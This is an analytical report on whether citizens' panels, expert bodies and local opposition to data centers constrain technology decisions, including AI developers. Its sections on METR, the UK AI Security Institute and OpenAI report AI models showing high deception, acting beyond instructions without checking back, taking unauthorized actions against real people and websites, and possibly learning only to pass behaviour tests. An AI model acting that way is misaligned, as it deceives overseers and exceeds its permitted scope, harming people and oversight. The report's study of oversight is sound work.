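The best evidence that a panel can have power of its own comes from South Korea. Moon Jae-in won the presidency in May 2017 after pledging to cancel two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, that were about 29 percent complete. Environmental groups supported the pledge. The builder, a state-owned utility, had spent about 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), and its workers and many residents near the site wanted construction to continue. In June the government announced that it would suspend construction and follow the decision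 of a citizens' panel. The utility's union physically blocked the board from meeting to approve the suspension, so the board met in a hotel the next day.

A committee led by a former supreme court judge had pollsters telephone about 20,000 people and drew 500 of them, balanced by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. The members studied materials from both sides for a month, and 471 of them took part in the final three-day session in October. At the start, 36.6 percent favored finishing the reactors, 27.6 percent favored stopping, and the rest were undecided. At the end, 59.5 percent favored finishing and 40.5 percent favored stopping. Moon accepted the result within two days, and construction resumed.

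This is much stronger evidence of influence than a match between two documents, because the president had taken a public position before the panel existed and the panel opposed it. The panel was temporary and had no lawyers or members to mobilize, yet the organized groups closest to the president lost.

Its power came from Moon's public promise, because he would have lost credibility with both camps if he had broken it. He had no room to reinterpret the promise, since the question had two possible answers and the committee had said in advance how large a majority would settle it. Macron had also made a promise, but he could break it on some of the 149 proposals and still claim to have kept most of it. In "GM Nation?", Britain's debate on GM crops, the minister promised only to reflect on the results.

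Guidance on running panels, however, discourages yes-or-no questions. The OECD's 2020 report reprints a checklist that treats issues needing only a yes or no as unsuitable for public deliberation, and framing advice that warns against such questions. These questions do make for poorer discussion, since members can't invent a third option, but they also leave a government unable to adopt only part of a yes.

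It also helped that the state owned the builder, so Moon needed neither a vote in parliament nor a private company's consent. And construction had stopped while the panel met. If it had continued, each month's spending would have strengthened the case for finishing.

Moon's own doubts may explain part of the reversal. A president determined to cancel the reactors could have done so in his first week, and the panel gave him a respectable way out of an expensive pledge. If he was already looking for one, the panel had less effect than the reversal suggests. Still, he risked losing either way.

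What happened to the panel's second answer shows how much the promise mattered. A 53 percent majority also favored reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power. Moon cited this in support of his existing plan to build no more reactors after these two. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, who had made no promise to the panel, reversed the plan after 2022.

### What AI companies did with public advice

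The companies that build frontier models have asked the public for advice several times, but they never promised beforehand to follow it.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, consulted about 1,000 Americans. The researchers turned the most popular rules into a "constitution", a written list of principles for training a model. They then trained one small model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Nearly all Claude users, however, continued to use models trained on Anthropic's constitution. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the public consultation, on respect for disability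 rights.

That one principle is a clear counterfactual effect, because the company named its source, but it is very small. According to Landemore, Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 that a small internal team had written with contributions from the model and a few outside experts. The company had also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The company learned about its customers this way, but they had no vote on the rules. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, calls the 2023 work "promising but still nascent".

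Through its 2023 program Democratic Inputs to AI, which Farrell discussed, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid each $100,000 to build prototypes for consulting the public. One team had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about the values behind their answers to hard questions, then mapped which values people thought wiser. Landemore, who advised the program, says it never came near the scale OpenAI could have supported.

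OpenAI did go further in August 2025. It asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond in difficult cases, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how the models should behave. Where the two differed, it changed some passages and declined to change others. The company was free to change nothing, as in the Spanish councils that Font and colleagues studied. Unlike many governments, it published what it had rejected.

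Meta's forums came closest to real deliberation, with small-group discussions and briefing materials from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. Forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024 each had more than 1,000 participants, who discussed questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and what data they should keep. Participants supported letting chatbots remember earlier conversations if users knew about it and could control it. In January 2025 Meta added this kind of memory to its assistant. ChatGPT already had a memory feature and Meta had strong commercial reasons to copy it, so counting the change as uptake could overstate the forums' influence.

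In 2025 Stanford's lab used the format for a forum sponsored jointly by a group of companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Joint sponsorship makes it harder for one company to suppress the findings, though each remained free to ignore them.

An AI version of the South Korean panel would need a single question, such as whether a company may release a particular model, and a commitment from whoever controls the release to wait for the answer and follow it. Waiting would put the company at a disadvantage, because the Korean committee took about three months, long enough for a competitor to release a new model. Landemore, who proposes a global deliberation, asks companies for their platforms and money but not for this kind of commitment.

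### Government panels on AI

During its presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, Belgium convened 60 residents, drawn by lot, to discuss AI. They met over three weekends between February and April and wrote messages for European leaders. They wanted AI to serve people's needs, with human control over important decisions and better public education about the technology.

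The panel came too late to influence the main decision. Negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, while the panel was still meeting. The institutions that received the panel's messages were planning their priorities for the next five years and had not promised to adopt any of its recommendations. The Belgian government convened the panel but couldn't commit the 26 other EU governments to those recommendations.

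Taiwan's experience the same spring was different. Fraudsters there were running online ads in which AI-generated versions of well-known people recommended bogus investments. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and assembled about 450 people, a group balanced to resemble the population, to discuss the problem online in groups of ten. They favored making platforms verify who was paying for an ad and holding platforms liable for losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and penalizes those that don't.

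The law passed four months after the panel, faster than anything in the French case. But scams were already a national scandal, the ministry wanted rules, and only the platforms stood to lose. The panel may have made it harder for the platforms to argue that the public would see verification as censorship. It helped Taiwan's ministry in roughly the way the Brussels panel helped the transport planners, and the government had the legal power to act. The law applies to the platforms that carry the advertisements but not to the developers whose models can produce them.

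## What do expert bodies achieve without public pressure?

Experts, like citizens' panels, can't deliver a bloc of votes. The social scientists who warned of trouble over GM food in 1995 had no more influence on British ministers than the lay panel had the year before. But in the 1970s a few biologists persuaded colleagues around the world to stop a promising line of research, and two chemists made the discovery that led to a treaty on the ozone layer. These biologists and chemists had advantages that AI experts mostly lack.

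### The biologists who paused their own work

By 1973 biologists could splice together DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA, and let bacteria copy it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues pointed out that the bacteria might escape the laboratory, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of splicing until someone had worked out how dangerous they were. Researchers seem to have complied.

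In February 1975, about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed that ordinary laboratory practice was enough for the safest experiments, while riskier ones needed sealed cabinets and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, should not be done at all. Lawyers at the meeting explained that a scientist might be personally liable for an accident, which reportedly made the audience more willing to accept strict rules.

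The meeting had no legal authority. Its conclusions gained force in June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biomedical research, turned them into guidelines. Laboratories that ignored them could lose their grants. Members of Congress then proposed more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but biologists lobbied against them and none passed. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as experiments found no special danger.

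The public had a say in at least one city, Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976 its council stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study them. The board recommended letting the work proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, and the council made those rules law in 1977. The law came well after the NIH guidelines appeared, so local pressure can't explain the guidelines.

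Asilomar succeeded partly because the scientists who set the limits on recombinant DNA research also had to obey them, and the pause delayed their work by months without threatening their careers. Hardly any company had money at stake. Genentech, the first big firm to use the technique, opened in 1976, a year after the conference. The organizers also made agreement easier by keeping biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, but this meant the conference didn't address the hardest questions.

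### Chemists, spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine breaks down ozone without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules.

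Many American shoppers switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants before their government acted, and in 1975 S. C. Johnson, the maker of Raid and Pledge, said it would stop using CFCs. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and hydrocarbon propellants could replace CFCs cheaply. Manufacturers therefore had little left to lose when federal agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British supermarkets' retreat from GM soy followed a similar pattern, except that the American shoppers were right about the science.

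CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning, where no good substitute was on sale. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for one around 1980, and world output of CFCs climbed again. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to make the US government regulate the remaining uses. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

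DuPont's conduct in March 1988 makes the experts' contribution unusually easy to judge. On March 4, its chief executive told three senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Eleven days later, an international panel of scientists led by NASA reported that ozone had fallen over the northern hemisphere too and that CFCs were the likely cause of the Antarctic hole. By the end of the month, DuPont had announced that it would stop making CFCs.

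DuPont acted on the evidence partly because doing so would cost it little. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year from a chemical and could earn $45 million from a replacement. A ban costs it $5 million a year, and less if its competitors have to switch as well. Without a replacement, the ban costs $50 million a year, so the company has ten times as much to lose and a stronger reason to hire its own scientists and dispute the findings. By 1988 DuPont was working on replacements again, and the treaty was already set to shrink the market for the old chemicals for every producer.

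So the ozone response was only partly the work of experts alone. They found the problem and settled the argument over its cause, but between those two steps, consumers and a lawsuit pushed the American government to act.

### The office Congress closed

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give its members independent advice on subjects such as nuclear waste, genetic testing and missile defense. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports, and by the end it cost about $22 million a year. Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, promised to shrink the government, and decided to start with Congress, and the office closed in September 1995.

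Critics fairly complained that a report from the Office of Technology Assessment could take two years and arrive after the vote it was meant to inform. Some Republicans also resented its skeptical reports on President Reagan's missile defense program. But closing the office saved little money, and it was easy to cut mainly because voters would not miss it, so no legislator risked a seat by closing it. Scientists protested, and a Republican congressman, Amo Houghton, tried to save it. The law that created the office still exists, so Congress could reopen it by funding it. House Democrats tried to do so in 2019 and failed.

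Experts without a movement behind them rely on somebody powerful continuing to want their advice. The biologists at Asilomar depended on a funder, the NIH, that wanted to hear from them. Germany's Ethics Commission had influence because Merkel needed a reason to change course.

### What AI's expert bodies can compel

Governments and nonprofits have built many expert bodies for AI since 2023, and most can only publish.

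| Body | What it can compel | What it can report |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nothing | The state of the research, without recommending policies |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Nothing | A yearly summary that must be "non-prescriptive" |
| European Commission | Documents, access for testing, safety measures, withdrawal from the EU market, fines | Its findings about a developer |
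| EU scientific panel | Nothing directly | Alerts to the Commission about risky models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Tests of models that companies share or that anyone can download |
| METR | Nothing | Reviews, on terms it agrees with each company |

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of researchers writes for governments. The UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts on AI in 2025, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, voted against appointing the members. Both groups can make it harder for ministers to claim ignorance, but neither can require a company to hand over documents.

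Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation. The scientific panel can warn the Commission that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but the Commission decides whether to act. The law therefore gives experts a way to reach a body with leverage, as the biologists had with the NIH.

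Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of losing control of AI, doubts that experts could do the job yet, even with more power. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on tests of behavior, but training may have taught the models only to pass them. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to prove false. Anyone with a balloon and an instrument could check the ozone chemists' prediction, but companies hold much of the evidence about AI.

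### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tries to get that evidence by invitation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating outside their developers' control.

On October 20, 2026, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In that section of the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had argued that misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk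 was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, a worrying reason because the models' abilities are growing quickly.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

On October 15 Anthropic announced better terms, under which six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The company could remove confidential details from their published analysis but not veto it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but METR was able to disclose this in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October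 2026* (2026). METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, a power banks don't have over their supervisors.

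Gyges wrote a month before the new terms, which improved the access but didn't change who grants it. METR has still had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. That would change what Anthropic published, which is easier to achieve than changing what it builds.

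### The UK's cyber tests

The UK government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI is part of a ministry, so an unfriendly government could close it as easily as Congress closed its own office. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

On December 1, 2026, the institute published tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network, which it had built with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also turned off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public version, according to AISI's *Cyber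 Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The result is still a large advance on the previous generation of models.

The response shows that the institute can influence those defending against cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That is sensible advice for a hospital or a bank, but neither can do anything about the model, which was already on the market.

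Expert testers can also cause harm. During one of the institute's cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed the incident and tightened its security.

### OpenAI shelves a model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report from that day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). No visible public campaign had targeted the model, and hardly anyone outside the company could have known enough about it to start one.

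OpenAI already had rules for such cases, which rate a model "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that rating, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It released the model on September 3, starting with a limited group. OpenAI has also described an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use.

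OpenAI was under plenty of other pressure at the time, so the delay may not show expertise working alone. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without authorization. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and that executives were due at the White House the next day. A release that went wrong in October would have been extremely embarrassing. The August delay suggests that the safety rules had some influence of their own, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

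Like DuPont, OpenAI also gave up fairly little, because it had a good substitute to sell. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and by early December its customers had GPT-6.2 Astra, so the company lost one version and perhaps two months. Its safety staff will be tested when a model fails and OpenAI has nothing nearly as good to sell in its place. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October showed that the staff's position is not secure.

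### If OpenAI had refused

If Jain's team had reported the same results and OpenAI's executives had decided to launch anyway, METR and the UK institute could have published a warning, provided they had tested the model and their agreements allowed it. The White House had only a voluntary framework, though the president could have pressed the company in private. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own published safety framework, but the developer writes that framework and can amend it.

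The European Commission could have demanded information, tested the model and ordered it off the EU market. But it doesn't license models in advance, so it would probably have acted after the launch, and its order wouldn't have covered American users.

The strongest check was within OpenAI's structure. When the company reorganized in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee of its controlling nonprofit could halt a release. The committee is an expert body, but it has this power because the two attorneys general, both elected officials, had to approve the reorganization. If the committee had sided with the executives, GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have gone on sale in the United States in October.

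## What has the opposition to data centers won?

By August 2026, more than 100 local governments in the United States had banned or restricted data centers, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Local governments have no say, however, over the release of a model like GPT-6.1 Astra. The opposition to data centers is probably the largest popular movement connected with AI so far, although many of the people in it may not be worried about AI.

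### Why a town can say no

Most sites are farmland or old business parks, so developers have to ask the local council to rezone them. The council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four parcels for a $6 billion data center. Opponents then filed 1,529 signatures, about 400 more than they needed, to force a public vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In November voters rejected all four rezonings.

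A data center also needs a lot of electricity, which gives utilities, regulators and governors a say. In summer 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new grid connections for data centers until ERCOT, the state's grid operator, had finished an audit. Developers also usually want public money. One source is a tax district, in which a city pays for a project's roads and pipes and recovers the cost from the extra property tax the project later generates. In spring 2026, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a rule requiring the city to hold a vote before it creates a large tax district.

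Opponents need to win only one of these decisions to stop a project. If a developer had an 80 percent chance of winning each of four independent decisions, it would win all four only 41 percent of the time.

Olson's theory also predicts an advantage for the opponents here. In Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, a developer proposed a data center that would have stood less than 500 feet from the nearest home and used three times as much electricity as the whole city. The neighbors had a great deal to lose, so they turned up at meetings. Few of the people who would have gained from a little more computing power vote in Monterey Park, because they live all over the world.

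These advantages shrink once a data center is built. Elon Musk's xAI built its supercomputer in Memphis in 122 days, and local groups have been fighting its pollution since.

### Who organizes, and over what

The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the opposition and sells detailed reports on it. Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026) reports that the count rose from 396 to 833, across 49 states. In some places, groups formed after only a rumor of a project. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights organization NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups.

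*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis, such as Memphis Community Against Pollution. The movement now also includes many conservatives. In South Carolina, Republicans have a bill to restrict tax breaks for data centers. Republican opponents tend to complain about secrecy, property values and the changing character of their area, while Democrats complain more about the environment.

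Both worry about electricity bills. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, said people brought up bills and data centers "almost every time". Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover power lines and other costs. If wholesale power makes up $60 of a $150 monthly bill, the increase would add $3.60 to $17.40 a month, plus a share of any new lines the utility builds for the data centers.

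It is much harder to say how many opponents object to AI itself. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites a University of Massachusetts poll in which only 11 percent of respondents would support an AI data center in their community, and an NBC exit poll from November in which 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The NBC question combined the two subjects, so its results don't distinguish voters angry about their power bills from voters afraid of losing their jobs to AI.

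The measures campaigners wrote are mostly about land and utilities. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, voters must now approve any development above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, whether or not it involves AI. A company could meet many of the local objections without changing its models, by paying for its own power plant, recycling its water and building farther from houses.

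### The votes

On June 2, 2026, Monterey Park became the first American city to ban data centers by public vote. Early returns had 86 percent in favor, according to Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*. Protests had already led the developer to withdraw in March and the council to pass a ban. Because of the vote, only another public vote can now lift the ban.

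In the November elections, voters favored restriction in 40 of 41 local measures, as Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Other totals differ slightly. Fortune counted 45 measures, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), and Mahoney counted nearly 40. Trackers have to decide whether a vote on industrial zoning, for instance, is a vote on data centers. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centers. Bonatesta's figure is the most useful because it is broken down by type. In every count, only one measure went the industry's way.

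| What voters did in November | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centers | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, required future votes or required financial guarantees | 5 |
| Opposed data centers in an advisory vote | 9 |
| Refused to allow or advance a particular project or site | 6 |

The 40 victories do not mean that 40 projects were stopped, because nine of the votes are nonbinding and four of the last six concerned the same project in Wilmington. More than half of the 41 measures were in Ohio, where the group Conserve Ohio helped towns draft them. All ten charter amendments the group supported passed, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

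The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected tighter reviews of large developments by 325 to 105. The measure wouldn't have affected the data center a company was already planning there, and the mayor said this wasn't simply a vote on data centers (Greenwood 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

Citizens' initiatives produced more than half of the measures, so most of the votes probably took place where opponents were already strong. But opposition extends beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

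Of the 47 data center measures Ballotpedia had counted in 2026 up to November 13, 46 went against data centers (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The opposition has since lost in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters on December 1 let the local government issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The two Clarksville votes bring the total to 49 measures, of which the opposition has won 46. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, vote later in December.

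These totals exclude campaigns that never reached a ballot. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. Campaigners for a statewide ban in Ohio needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1, but Ohioans voted only on local measures in November. In Mason, Michigan, 700 signatures were enough to make the city council repeal a data center ordinance that opponents thought too weak, because the council didn't want to wait months for a vote. The repeal left the city without the rules it had written.

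### States and Congress

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers that use more than 20 megawatts, according to a memo by the North Dakota Legislature (2026). By August New York had become the first state with a moratorium in force. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, had vetoed a moratorium bill in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. Legislators have introduced similar bills in 15 states, but most have not advanced. Local officials have moved faster. By August, in most states at least one city or county had acted to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

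Some local governments are acting before any developer arrives. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium in June, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one in August that lasts through 2031. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists both as places with no specific project to stop. Counts of cancellations will not include any projects these rules deter.

The Texas pause is the hardest to explain by protest alone. In July Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called on him to impose a moratorium, and within weeks he ordered the pause and the audit. He may have been responding to the campaign, but he also had good reason to worry about the grid, because so many large customers wanted to connect at once. Hinojosa beat him in November. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates electricity prices for the first time since 1996,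 and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause on construction.

Democrats did well almost everywhere in November, so data centers don't explain all of these results. Before the election, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides races. The industry's money didn't decide many either. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, belongs to a network that spent millions of dollars on races around the country. Ruddock reports that the spending achieved little.

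The movement has won almost nothing in Congress. The House overwhelmingly passed a bill on electricity costs, but it would only require state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the power they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). A Democrat blocked the bill in the Senate on September 17, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill*.

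The national moratorium that Sanders proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has passed neither chamber. But in November Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House committee that decides which bills reach a vote, joined other leading Democrats in urging a moratorium. President Trump, who would have to sign it, has said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026).

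### How far the totals mislead

Several organizations publish running totals of what the opposition has stopped, and the totals measure different things.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Projects | Value | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
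| Relae | July to September | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |
| Heatmap | July to September | Not given | $130 billion | Canceled |

The second row comes from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The third comes from Relae, a climate consultancy, as reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). The last comes from *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) by Heatmap, a news outlet that also sells data on local opposition. Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and even that is probably too low, since only about 60 percent of projects have a disclosed cost.

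The $130 billion figure for the first quarter combines projects that opponents blocked with projects they only delayed. An earlier count by Data Center Watch, which listed the two separately, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion in projects and delayed $46 billion, so they had blocked 28 percent of the total. If the same share applied to the first quarter, about $37 billion would have been blocked and $93 billion delayed.

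Some of the blocked projects then reappear in another county. Nobody has measured how many, but if half do, by value, about $18 billion worth is never built anywhere. The largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap, or about $200 billion a quarter. The headline figure equals 65 percent of a quarter's spending, and the $18 billion equals 9 percent. The loss would be about 4 percent if developers rebuilt four-fifths of the blocked projects elsewhere, and about 15 percent if they rebuilt only a fifth.

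The 28 percent may be out of date. Heatmap counts at least $260 billion in canceled projects in the first nine months of 2026, and it estimates that developers canceled about half of all the projects that met local opposition this year. If we assume again that half of the canceled spending reappears elsewhere, its $130 billion figure for the third quarter implies a serious loss, about a third of a quarter's spending. Both comparisons are rough, because companies would have spent the money on a canceled project over several years, and many proposals would have failed anyway.

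These counts also include projects that stopped after protests, but not necessarily because of them. Natelli Investments withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt data center in Wake County, North Carolina, after residents protested and signed petitions. The company blamed delays from changes to the zoning rules. Protest may have led to those changes, or the company may have had trouble finding customers or power. The causes are somewhat clearer for Relae's 16 stopped projects, because local governments formally denied seven and ended four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

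### Jobs, taxes and local control

After the Monterey Park vote, Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the ban signaled to investors that the area was "closed for business". She argued that residents would lose jobs and tax revenue to neighboring areas or other states. Construction unions make the same point about jobs. However, a finished data center employs few people for its size, so a town gets fewer permanent jobs than the building's price suggests.

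The tax argument is stronger, but it depends on how much of the tax a town waives. Suppose a $2 billion data center would owe $20 million a year in property tax to a town of 10,000 people. That is $2,000 per resident, and the total could pay for a new school within a few years. If the town waives 80 percent to attract the project, $400 per resident is left. States also give up revenue. The research group Good Jobs First projects that the Texas sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock.

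A town that refuses a data center on a good site can make itself poorer. Its residents may still prefer quiet, and they have to live with the result either way. There is a better case for charging developers the full cost of their electricity than for a ban, because the charge protects households and still allows worthwhile projects.

Some government decisions have limited residents' say over data centers. In Independence, Missouri, residents petitioned for a vote on tax incentives for a data center. The city refused, and in March a judge ruled that the measure wasn't subject to a referendum. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers and to offer them sites on federal land, where county zoning has much less force.

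Others have attacked the opponents' motives. Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion data center project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund national organizations that oppose such projects. Experts told Rogelberg that there was little evidence for this.

### A real constraint, or a change of address?

Companies were still building data centers at a record pace in the first half of 2026, when Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, long the industry's center, according to figures from the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). The largest companies kept pursuing multibillion-dollar projects in the fall despite state restrictions (Bousquin, 2026, *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums*).

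Some towns are competing for the data centers their neighbors refuse. The City of Industry and Vernon, a short drive from Monterey Park, want to offer data centers faster permits and tax incentives. Each has about 300 permanent residents, so hardly anyone there will object. Most of the people who would breathe the exhaust from backup generators live in surrounding cities and can't vote in either one. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, but Superior's rules don't apply there. If organized towns keep refusing, developers will look for places that are less able to refuse, which is the problem the Memphis groups started out fighting.

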